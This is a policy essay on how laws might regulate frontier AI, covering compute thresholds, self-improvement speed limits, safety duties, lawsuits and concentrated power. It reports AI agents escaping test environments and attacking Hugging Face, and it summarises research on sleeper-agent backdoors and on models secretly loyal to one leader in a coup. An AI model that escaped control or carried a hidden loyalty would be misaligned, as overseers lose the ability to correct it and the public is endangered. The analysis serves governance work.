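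It would also spare the regulator some questions about how to count compute, such as whether wasted compute counts twice when a developer restarts a failed training run from a saved copy, and when training ends if a model keeps learning while customers use it. Ball and Ramakrishnan's hardest case is a covered model that discovers a better design for neural networks, which its developer then uses to train a second model with far less compute. The law would have to say whether the second model inherits the first one's status, and whether the answer changes if human researchers did half the work. Different states may answer these questions differently, and developers could exploit the differences.

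Some risks don't belong to any single model. A company may have to protect the secret methods behind its models, or stop an employee from sabotaging its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that American law already regulates whole companies in finance and insurance, where risky products change quickly. They also think the main purpose of frontier regulation, for now, is to find out how serious the risks are. That is easier if the regulator can look at everything a company does without first having to know which of its models will cause trouble.

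Three weeks earlier, however, Bommasani and colleagues had considered generic thresholds based on the developer undesirable, because small companies can build influential and risky models, as DeepSeek had shown. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI also had fairly few employees. A headcount threshold could, in addition, cover huge companies from other industries that were only trying out AI.

Bommasani and colleagues criticised ordinary measures of company size because they ignore how the AI industry works. Spending on AI research is less open to this criticism, since a supermarket chain with 200,000 employees may spend very little on it. But a spending threshold would still cover a carmaker that spends $2 billion a year on self-driving software, for no good reason. Drafters could exclude the carmaker by covering only companies that also develop general-purpose models, though they would then have to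 define those models, as the EU does.

A more serious objection to entity-based regulation is that small firms can also build capable models. If the compute needed for a capability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that took $300 million of compute can be matched three years later for about $11 million at the same prices. A company with that budget would be far below any threshold meant to cover five or ten firms. A defender of entity-based regulation could reply that the regulator should by then have learned from the large companies whether the capability is dangerous, and that the legislature can ban or restrict it directly. This works only if the legislature acts within those three years.

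Spin-offs could get round the law much sooner. Suppose the threshold is $500 million in annual spending, and a company that spends $800 million moves its riskiest project into a new firm with a budget of $100 million. If the old company owns the new one, the law can add their spending together, as SB 53 does with affiliates' revenue. If outside investors own the new firm, or the researchers leave and found it themselves, there may be no affiliate to count. The statute could extend the duties to anyone who receives a covered company's weights, but methods that researchers remember are much harder to trace.

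A spending threshold is otherwise practical. A company knows last year's spending before it starts this year's training runs, and auditors can examine its accounts. The company can still influence the total by classifying research as product development. If it owns data centres, it can also choose what one division charges another for computing.

### AI that builds AI

All these triggers cover developers or models because of what they might lead to. Lawmakers could instead regulate the step that worries them, recursive self-improvement. In this process, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones, perhaps faster than people can supervise.

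The recommendations that Governor Newsom released in November 2026 include a power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement. Random Lengths News describes recursive self-improvement as a scenario in which a model can design its successor without human input. If the law adopted that definition, the cap might not apply to anyone yet. Amodei says that today's models can't build a successor without people but may be able to in the near future, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of his proposals. But Claude already writes more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems. An engineer who approves that code after a quick glance has provided human input, so a developer could stay outside the definition while people did less and less of the work.

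A useful cap would require measuring how much of the research AI does. Even with Anthropic's internal data, researchers at METR and Anthropic remained very unsure how the evidence fitted together. A regulator with similar access could probably tell whether automation was rising, but it would struggle to prove that a company had exceeded a precise limit.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes something easier to measure. His five principles for legislation include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". After finishing a new frontier model, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build a more capable one, and an agency could extend the wait. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, reports that Amodei compares this to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

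The wait limits how many times a year one model can help build the next. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six. If each generation doubled research productivity, four would multiply it by 16 and six by 64, so the choice between 60 and 90 days matters. Neither wait limits how much each generation can improve on the last, and older models can keep working during the wait.

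Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the rule for itself, which would allow up to 26 generations a year. It applies to any new model that advances the frontier but exempts safety work. Anthropic also postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders cannot confirm the delay because they never saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety work. Safety work is hard to separate from other work, because a model that writes better software for running experiments helps both the safety team and the people building the next model.

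A law could do more than a voluntary promise here. Amodei wants independent evaluators to have "employee-like access" to developers, and these evaluators could read the logs of which teams used a new model and when. The evaluators would still have to judge what the work was for. But a rule with no exemption would be worse in one respect, because it would stop researchers from using the new model to study it.

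The timing suits this danger because the duty begins when a model is finished, before it can contribute to its successor. But the rule doesn't cover a dangerous model that people build without AI's help, or an existing model that criminals use to attack a hospital. Amodei would address those through his other principles, such as risk assessments before training and tests that could block a release. Representative Greg Casar wants to go further and ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, has the opposite worry. He argues that Amodei ignores the question of who will supervise the regulator, and that established companies will end up writing the rules.

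A waiting period also needs a threshold to determine which models trigger it. Compute would miss efficient models, loss would miss the gains from reinforcement learning, and a capability index would leave close cases in doubt. If a developer improved one model a little every week, and no single change was large enough to count as a new frontier model, the waiting period might never begin.

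## What would a law organised around safety require?

A trigger determines which developers a law covers, but not how safe they have to be. A legislature can set the safety requirement in at least five ways, which differ in who has to prove what, and when.

| Form of the law | Who must prove what | When |
|---|---|---|
| General duty of care | The state or an injured person proves that the developer was careless | Usually after harm, though a regulator may act sooner |
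| Maximum tolerated risk | The developer proves that the risk is below the limit, or the regulator proves that it is above; the statute must choose | Before training or release |
| Safety case | The developer proves that its system is safe enough | Before each step that needs approval |
| Liability after harm | The injured person proves the harm and its cause, and under some rules carelessness too | After harm |
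| Power to stop a model | An official shows evidence of danger | During the emergency, usually with court review afterwards |

A duty of care requires a developer to take the precautions that a reasonable developer would take. American judges sometimes explain this with a formula from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. A company is careless if it skips a precaution for which

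B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent and L the size of that harm. Suppose better isolation of a developer's test machines costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a $500 million break-in from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The precaution is worth 0.01 × $500 million, or $5 million, so the developer should have paid for it. The hard part is the 1 per cent. Barge owners had many years of accidents to learn from, and AI developers have very few.

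A maximum tolerated risk puts a probability into the law, as aviation rules do. The burden of proof then matters, because testing often can't show whether a model is within the limit. Suppose the limit is a one in 1,000 chance that a model escapes its test environment in any one run, and the developer completes 1,000 runs without an escape. If the true chance per run is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5 per cent only when p reaches about three in 1,000. At the usual 95 per cent confidence, the results are therefore compatible with a risk three times the limit. On this evidence, a developer couldn't prove compliance and a regulator couldn't prove a breach. The developer would need about 3,000 runs without an escape to prove compliance, and even that result would mean little if the model recognised the tests.

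A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. British offshore oil operators already have to produce them. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four arguments an AI developer could make: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, the developer's controls would prevent one, the model would not cause one even if it could, or trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. Inability is the easiest to show, but developers can no longer argue it once models become capable enough. Before training, the developer has no model to test, so its case would have to cover the security of its machines, the points at which it will pause training to run tests, and the results that would make it stop training.

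Liability after harm doesn't require anyone to forecast what a model will do, but a company can't pay more than it has. If a company with $20 billion in assets runs a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion in damage, the expected harm is $1 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $200 million. Liability alone gives it no financial reason to spend more than $200 million on prevention. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap if insurers were willing to sell it.

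A power to stop a model covers dangers that nobody foresaw, provided that an official learns of them in time.

### SB 1047 and the veto

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, combined several of these forms. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, make sure it could shut the model down completely, and write a safety protocol. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill defined critical harm as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or harms of similar gravity.

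A compute threshold still decided who had this duty. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute to train. It also covered versions of those models whose fine-tuning took more than 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million of compute. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute figure. According to LegiPlex, a board would have had to approve the regulations before they took effect.

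Under the bill, judges deciding what was "reasonable" would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of companies that made similarly powerful models. The comparison would have made the duty easier to apply, but a careless company could have met it if its competitors were careless too.

Earlier drafts had required "reasonable assurance" of safety, which is closer to a safety case. Amendments in August 2024 replaced that standard with reasonable care and limited the main penalties to violations that had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. In those cases, the Attorney General could have sought up to 10 per cent of the model's compute cost for a first violation and up to 30 per cent for later ones. For a model just over the cost threshold, the maximum first penalty would have been about $10 million.

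Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, so it imposed strict standards on even the basic functions of a large system. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 quotes his conclusion that regulation "needs to keep pace with the technology itself".

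This is mostly an argument against the trigger. A law consistent with it could have kept the duty of care and extended it to dangerous small models. Instead, SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, kept the 10^26 threshold and dropped the duty of care. The Assembly's analysts described it as a "light-touch approach" that relies on transparency to make developers safe. Newsom's main objection to the vetoed bill therefore also applies to SB 53, although SB 53 places a much smaller burden on developers it wrongly covers.

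### Does any law require adequate safety?

In the summer of 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group in Washington, argued that no existing or proposed law included the main requirement: that a developer's safety practices adequately address the risks of frontier development. Its paper, *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by Iskandar Haykel and Bradford Kimball, also claimed that each of the three leading developers had retreated from its own safety commitments, or worked around them, in the previous two years.

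One test of the claim is whether anyone can reject a developer's safety plan for being too weak. In California nobody can, so a company could publish a plan with weak tests, follow it and still comply with SB 53.

Illinois's SB 315 seems to have the same gap. Jefferson Public Radio describes the Illinois and New York laws as similar to California's, and ARI's longer follow-up proposal, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, places all three among statutes that require frameworks without guaranteeing that they are adequate. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended version does not.

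The EU AI Act contradicts the claim as worded. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk and ensure an "adequate level" of cybersecurity. A provider that doesn't follow the EU's voluntary code of practice must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. The Commission can also demand mitigation if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern, and it can restrict or recall the model. ARI was writing about federal legislation and may have had only American law in mind.

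Even so, the European requirement is weaker than it looks, because developers write their own acceptance criteria. Under the code, a developer must decide in advance which risks are acceptable and go ahead only if its model meets those criteria. The Commission can object to the criteria, but it is uncertain whether it will, since it has been able to impose fines only since August 2026.

ARI's own proposal would give that judgement to a federal regulator. Each covered developer would publish a framework for five kinds of risk: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, cyberattacks, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control. Federal examiners would check whether the developer followed its framework, and separately whether the framework met the government's minimum standards. ARI would let licensed private firms do some of the first check but never the second. The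 regulator would update the standards regularly, and no update could reduce the public's margin of safety.

The proposal shifts the burden of proof towards the developer. If examiners and a company disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, ARI would have the company halt further development or deployment until they resolve the dispute. Companies would then have a good reason to settle doubts early, but an examiner could also stall a company for months by raising doubts, so the procedure would need deadlines.

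These duties would apply only to developers that have started training a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. ARI admits that compute is an imperfect proxy and wants the regulator to replace it with a definition based on capability when one becomes workable.

### California's proposed duties

By November 2026 California had a proposal that would also require adequacy. The Los Angeles Times article *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* reported that Governor Newsom presented the state's 85-page plan in Washington as a template for federal law. He summarised its central recommendation as having the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards and having independent testers check compliance during training, development and deployment. The legislature would still have to decide exactly which developers to cover.

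The outside testers would be licensed "independent verification organisations". They would turn the state's standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News. The lack of redactions matters because a developer that controls publication can remove the evidence an evaluator relied on most, as METR's assessment of Anthropic showed.

Auditors also depend on the companies they audit. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing that evaluators feel "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, CalMatters reported. The plan suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to companies. It would also let the state revoke the licence of an auditor that lost its independence or technical competence.

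Developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, and would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. They would also have to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. That figure would inform the regulator but would not determine whether a developer had broken the law.

If a company refused to contain a dangerous system, state officials could order a shutdown. UA.News, citing the Anadolu news agency, reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people would lose control of the system. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that worked and withdraw the order once the danger passed. The state's Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and update its guidance.

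ARI's version of this power requires the government, rather than the developer, to go to court. A federal order takes effect at once but lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it, and the court must find substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Under California's plan, the order stays in force pending court review, and a developer must seek an injunction to suspend it. ARI's version protects the company better if the evidence is thin, because the government must defend the order within three days, but California's protects the public better if the evidence takes weeks to assemble.

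### California v. OpenAI

A state can also sue a developer without an AI statute. On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites only two provisions, neither of which depends on how much compute OpenAI used: section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, which begins the Unfair Competition Law, and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public bodies act against a public nuisance.

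The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Under it, California alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. California also alleges a public nuisance, which is a harm to a community or a considerable number of people. It argues that the potential harm from unsafe training and testing outweighs their social value, so a judge would have to weigh the harm against the value, much as in the formula for reasonable care.

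The case shows that a general law can address training and testing as well as products on sale. The complaint concerns experimental models from which OpenAI had allegedly removed the safeguards it puts in its public ones. Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and had missed or ignored signs that agents had already left the test environment. He can use OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back almost a decade, to prove this. The warnings are fair evidence of what the company knew, but using them this way might lead other developers to publish fewer.

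Suing after the fact also leaves the state dependent on the defendant for information. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control over its agents during tests, but answered subpoenas with little beyond public material and redacted messages. In CBS News's *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem every major laboratory had found, and that OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand it. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

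The penalties are small by industry standards. California asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the two companies together would owe $400,000. A court that counted every misled customer separately could reach a far larger sum.

The stronger remedy is a change in conduct. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If he wins, the judge may have to define a secure test environment for OpenAI alone, while its competitors continue under the old rules.

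### The federal government and Anthropic's models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, asking developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, the National Security Agency and other agencies would build a classified benchmark to decide which models qualify. The trigger is therefore tested capability. Participation is voluntary, and Section 3 states that nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

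Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend all access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own staff. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, as Hendrix reported in *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026). The department used its export control powers, so the legal question was who could use the models. According to Anthropic, the government's actual worry was a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards. The company replied that models already on the market posed the same risk.

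Accounts of the deadline conflict. According to Mondaq's *License To Model*, the department's directive gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Demir (2026), in *Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove AI models*, relays an Axios report that officials made the 90-minute demand when they contacted the company at 1 pm, and that the letter came later, by 5.30 pm. Axios relied on one unnamed source, who also claimed that the government had tested Fable before release and approved it. If so, passing the government's review gave Anthropic little protection.

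Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. But it objected that this decision did not come from a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*. The criticism is reasonable whatever one thinks of Fable, because the letter didn't specify the danger and Anthropic couldn't tell what would remove it.

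Such discretion also invites favouritism. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned that the administration could use the order's early-access provisions against companies it is in conflict with. Anthropic was already suing over the Defense Department's decision to label it a supply-chain risk.

ARI reported that the administration had also asked OpenAI to withhold GPT-5.6 temporarily, and ARI called the result a de facto licensing scheme. In October the government still hadn't published its framework, and Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that nobody outside the government could be sure which models it covered. With a compute threshold, developers would at least have known whether they needed to ask permission.

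### Vagueness and notice

Developers object that a general safety duty doesn't tell them what to do, and that they would learn its meaning only when a court ruled against them. The usual reply is that an agency can publish guidance on minimum tests and security measures, with the general duty covering whatever the guidance misses. California's proposed standards would work this way if the legislature also passed a duty of care.

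Guidance also raises the question of whether a company that follows it is safe from lawsuits. California signed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405. Under these laws, audits are voluntary but can help reduce a company's liability, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. ARI rejects any such protection for companies that comply with a federal scheme. Protection gives developers certainty and a reason to pay for audits, but it also removes much of their incentive to address dangers missing from the auditor's checklist. This is a serious drawback when models gain abilities nobody predicted.

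Notice before training is harder to provide, because nobody yet knows what the model will do. A duty can still cover what the developer controls at that stage. For example, OpenAI didn't need to predict everything its models could do in order to know whether its test machines could reach the internet.

Gillian Hadfield, a law professor at Johns Hopkins University who advised on California's report, would begin with registration. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026), she recalls a proposal she made in 2023 with Tino Cuéllar, now at Anthropic, and Tim O'Reilly. Developers would have to register their most advanced models before deploying them in the country. They would confidentially tell the government each model's size, training data, test results, and known abilities and risks, but they wouldn't have to pass any test.

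Registration would initially apply to models just larger than GPT-4, which was then the largest available. This threshold marks where the government stops knowing what developers are building. Hadfield is explicit that it doesn't mark where danger begins, so requiring a harmless model above it to register would not be a mistake in the law.

Commercial buyers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, which would also help enforce the registration rule against foreign developers. The government could halt a dangerous model by suspending its registration, perhaps with software that checked the registration each time a customer called the model. But suspension would only cut off customers. At least one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased, so suspension would not have stopped it. Hadfield leaves open whether models used only internally should be registered, but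 a law on training would have to require this.

### Courts and the measurement of risk

Judges and juries have little experience of AI training, and the expert witnesses may well work for AI companies or want to. Licensed auditors would supply some of the missing knowledge. Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose regulatory markets. The government would set an outcome, such as that a model must not help a terrorist group develop a biological weapon more than existing tools do. Licensed private firms would compete to turn that outcome into tests and requirements, and each developer would have to choose one of these firms.

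Competition could produce better tests, but it could also reward the most lenient auditor. Hadfield's answer is for the government to license the firms and require them to keep showing that their methods achieve the outcome. The government would need its own expertise to check this, so ARI wants federal examiners to run a share of the tests permanently. ARI also notes that there is no healthy market in such audits yet.

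None of this produces an agreed measure of risk. Hadfield acknowledges that there is no established science for evaluating a particular AI system's risks or reliably reducing them. Drug developers, by contrast, know which risks to look for and how to run and interpret a clinical trial. Defining an outcome relative to existing tools avoids the need to choose an absolute probability, but somebody must still estimate how much a model helps, and competent auditors might disagree.

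ARI plans for that disagreement. In the final phase of its scheme, the developer would choose one auditor for each kind of risk, the government would assign another, and federal officials would settle any differences. Until they did, whether training continued would depend on who bore the burden of proof.

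## What would a law against concentrated power require?

A legislature guarding against concentrated power would first have to say whose power it meant. A few companies could dominate the market for AI. A company, or a faction inside one, could use AI to take political control. A government already in office could use it to escape the limits that courts, legislators and officials place on it.

| Danger | Evidence that would show it | Duties that would address it |
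|---|---|---|
| A few firms dominate a market | Large market shares that last for years; prices far above cost; customers who can't switch | Deal with rivals on equal terms; keep some businesses separate |
| A firm or faction takes political control | Models with hidden instructions; a few people using unrestricted models without records; one supplier for the whole army | Audit models for hidden loyalties; log all use; buy from several suppliers |
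| A government escapes its checks | AI in place of officials who could refuse an unlawful order; surveillance without warrants; systems that answer to one office | Limit official use; open the records to courts and legislators |

These dangers can occur separately. A company might hold 80 per cent of a market and have no political ambitions, while a faction could stage a coup with a model that had never made money. The Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, treats them as one problem. Its *Envisioning and Governing AI in the Public Interest* warns that the power of Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI could lead to surveillance, manipulation, lost jobs and the capture of public infrastructure. But breaking up those companies might lower prices without reducing surveillance, since the smaller companies that replaced them could monitor people just as thoroughly.

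Ordinary lobbying and election spending fall well short of political control, because opponents can respond with money and votes of their own. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes a journalist's post saying that Meta put $65 million into the 2026 midterm elections and then took $25 million back. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The sign of a takeover would be that a group no longer needed anyone else's cooperation.

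### How a small group could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research nonprofit Forethought, starts from that need for cooperation. Anyone who tries to seize power today depends on soldiers, officials and technicians, who may stop the attempt if enough of them refuse to help. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI that could do their jobs would remove this safeguard, even in an established democracy. A head of state could openly replace staff with AI systems that obeyed him alone.

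The leader of an AI company could secretly do something similar by training models to be loyal to him while they appeared to serve their users. An army might test such a model, find nothing wrong and deploy it. If the model helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

A small group could also keep the most capable models to itself and use them to develop weapons, plan strategy, persuade people and break into computers. The size of a training cluster gives some idea of how many copies the group could run. A cluster that performs 10^26 operations in 100 days performs about 1.2 × 10^19 a second. A model with 400 billion active parameters needs about 8 × 10^11 operations to generate one token, or fragment of text, so the cluster could generate about 14 million tokens a second. Chips are usually less efficient at generating text than at training, but even at a tenth of that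 speed, the group could run about 140,000 copies continuously, each generating ten tokens a second.

In *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, Wiblin (2025) distinguishes the routes such a group might take. It could subvert an existing army or build its own armed force. Leaders who had won an election could use AI to dismantle the checks on them, the third danger in the table.

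Two experiments at Anthropic are relevant to hidden loyalties. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when it said 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden aim and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the aim, and the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, did not. A conspirator would probably hide a loyalty better than researchers hide a test objective, but the results suggest that a law requiring audits for hidden loyalties should give auditors the weights and training data.

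Davidson and colleagues propose several duties for developers:

- write rules against helping with a coup into the documents that set a model's intended behaviour, and into contracts with governments;
- have independent teams audit models for secret loyalties;
- secure the weights, so that nobody can tamper with a model or take a copy without safeguards;
- tell outsiders what their models can do and how they use their computing power;
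- give several independent parties access to the most capable models.

Governments would make these duties binding through legislation or through the terms on which they buy AI. They would also accept limits on themselves. They would buy military AI from more than one supplier, and no single person could direct enough of it to stage a coup. Legislatures would have their own technical experts, so they didn't have to rely on the executive's.

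The argument depends on AI that can replace soldiers and officials, and no government has yet handed its army to such systems, so sceptics can fairly call the danger speculative. But audits and logs cost little compared with training, and a legislature may be unable to require them once somebody has the power to ignore it. The rule that a model must refuse unlawful orders raises a harder problem, because in a constitutional crisis both sides claim to be acting lawfully. Somebody has to decide in advance whose orders the model should treat as valid, and that person then holds some of the power the rule was meant to disperse.

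Enforcement is difficult for a similar reason. A federal department can police a company, but it is a poor check on the president who appoints its head. Mother Jones complains that Anthropic's draft bill would concentrate regulatory power in a single agency, because only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model. A judge could stop the department from overusing that power, but couldn't make it act against a friendly company. A law aimed at the third danger would need to let others start cases, such as state attorneys general, inspectors who answer to the legislature, or employees protected from dismissal.

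Governments already have considerable leverage over AI developers. The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026 and in June forced a suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that lasted nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Neither step shows an attempt to escape constitutional limits, but a government that wanted to escape them could use the same leverage to demand models that obeyed it.

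### What a compute count can't show

A regulator can use training compute to identify the few organisations with the chips, money and staff to build a frontier model. But compute doesn't show who can use the model or whether anyone can check how they use it. Two companies could each train a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and one might record every use for its board and outside auditors to read, while the other's chief executive has a private copy that refuses no request.

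Adding a hidden loyalty would hardly change it. Fine-tuning a model with 400 billion parameters on 100 million fragments of text takes

6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^8 = 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP

If the model originally took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, this increases the total by about five millionths, far less than the European Commission's 30 per cent margin of error. A share sale, a merger or a government order can also change who controls a model without any computation. To enforce a law against concentrated power, regulators would therefore need other information, such as who owns the developer, who can change or run its models without a second person's approval, and which public bodies depend on the models.

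### The antimonopoly approach

Market dominance is the best understood of the three dangers, and the law already has tools for it. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) divide the industry into layers: chips, cloud computing, models and the applications that run on them. They argue that the technology itself encourages concentration, both within single layers and through companies that own businesses in several.

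How concentrated the AI industry looks depends on the layer measured, such as models or chips. A common measure is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share. American merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Ten model developers with 10 per cent each give an index of 10 × 10², or 1,000, well below that threshold. Suppose they all buy chips in a market where one supplier has 80 per cent and two others have 10 per cent each. The index for chips is then 6,600, and the competing developers all depend on the same supplier.

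The remedies come largely from the law on railways, telephone networks and other utilities. Under structural separation, a cloud company couldn't also own a model developer that competed with its customers. A non-discrimination rule would let it own one but require it to rent computing to rivals on equal terms. Under a public option, the government would offer computing. Ordinary antitrust suits would continue alongside these measures. None of these remedies depends on the size of a training run, and a cloud company could have duties even if it never trained a model.

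Sitaraman and Narechania (2023) argue in *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that monopoly affects safety as well as prices, and that it can harm users and threaten national security and resilience. Resilience is the clearest case. If every hospital runs on one company's model, a single flaw or outage can stop them all.

One objection to a law against concentrated power is that the market for models corrects itself. Sitaraman's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* begins with DeepSeek, a small Chinese developer whose model matched or beat those of the American giants with a fraction of their resources. DeepSeek's success suggests that a lead in models may not last, but it is much weaker evidence about chips. DeepSeek's head later said he couldn't get nearly enough of them, though American export controls were a large part of the reason.

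Antimonopoly law helps limit political control mainly by giving governments and citizens more than one supplier. It does little to restrain a state that escapes the checks on its power, because ten competing companies can all sell to the same ministry.

### California's public computing cluster

SB 53, the California law with the 10^26 threshold, also contains a public option in the antimonopoly sense. It provides for a consortium to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give researchers and others access to computing they couldn't otherwise afford. The consortium is supposed to try to place the cluster within the University of California. This part of the Act takes effect only if the legislature appropriates money for it.

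How much power the cluster dispersed would depend on its budget. At the earlier estimate of about $125 million for 10^26 operations, which assumes the speed Meta's chips achieved, $50 million a year would buy 4 × 10^25 operations. That would train roughly one model the size of Llama 3.1 405B each year if nobody else used the machines, which wouldn't make the university a rival to the leading developers.

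The cluster could do more for independent knowledge. A professor who can run and retrain large models doesn't need a developer's permission to study how they fail, and can testify without worrying about losing access. Legislators and courts would have experts whose careers didn't depend on the companies. The cluster's managers would hold a little power, since they would choose which projects got time on it. A safety reviewer would also have to ask what people were training there, particularly with biological data.

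### When safety and dispersed power conflict

A regulator worried about accidents would like few developers, each under close supervision. Someone worried about a takeover would like many, so that the others could expose or resist any one that tried it. A crude formula shows how the two aims pull apart. Let n be the number of developers, a the yearly chance that any one of them causes a catastrophe by accident, and b the chance that a lone developer would seize power. Assume that rivals reduce the second danger in proportion to their number. The total risk is then about

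n × a + b/n

which is lowest when n = √(b/a). If a is 0.1 per cent and b is 10 per cent, the best number is ten. If accidents are ten times as likely, it falls to about three. Nobody knows either figure, and the assumption about rivals fails if they collude or if one of them is far ahead. But people who agree that both dangers are real can still disagree about licensing, simply because they guess differently at a and b.

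Licensing large training runs reduces the number of actors who control frontier models. It keeps out careless newcomers and gives inspectors fewer sites to visit, but the licensing body decides who may compete, and companies that already have licences have an incentive to keep others out. Publishing a model's weights has the opposite effect, because anyone with enough hardware can then run, study and change the model. However, nobody can recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards with a little fine-tuning.

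Open release also disperses less power than it seems to, because the amount of work a group can get from a model depends on its hardware. With the same open weights, a group with the cluster described earlier could run 140,000 copies, while a university with a thousandth of the hardware could run 140.

Some of the duties in *AI-Enabled Coups* avoid the conflict. Legislators, courts and rival companies could use a developer's best model through a logged connection while the weights stayed in a secure building. This would prevent exclusive access without giving criminals a copy to modify. Security against theft and independent audits also protect both goods. The two goods conflict most over how many organisations may train frontier models.

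### Belfield's four institutions

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (September 2024), the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield describes a set of institutions that would put most frontier training under public control. All of them are based on access to advanced chips.

Domestic regulators would start by requiring a risk assessment before each frontier training run and might later require companies to get approval. Only companies that complied could accumulate enough chips for a frontier run. An international agency would monitor these national systems, and under a Secure Chips Agreement, countries without a certified system couldn't import the most advanced chips. The United States and its allies could also run a joint public-private project to train frontier models. Belfield would start this project with a pilot, and later bring in the remaining projects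 and reach agreements with adversaries.

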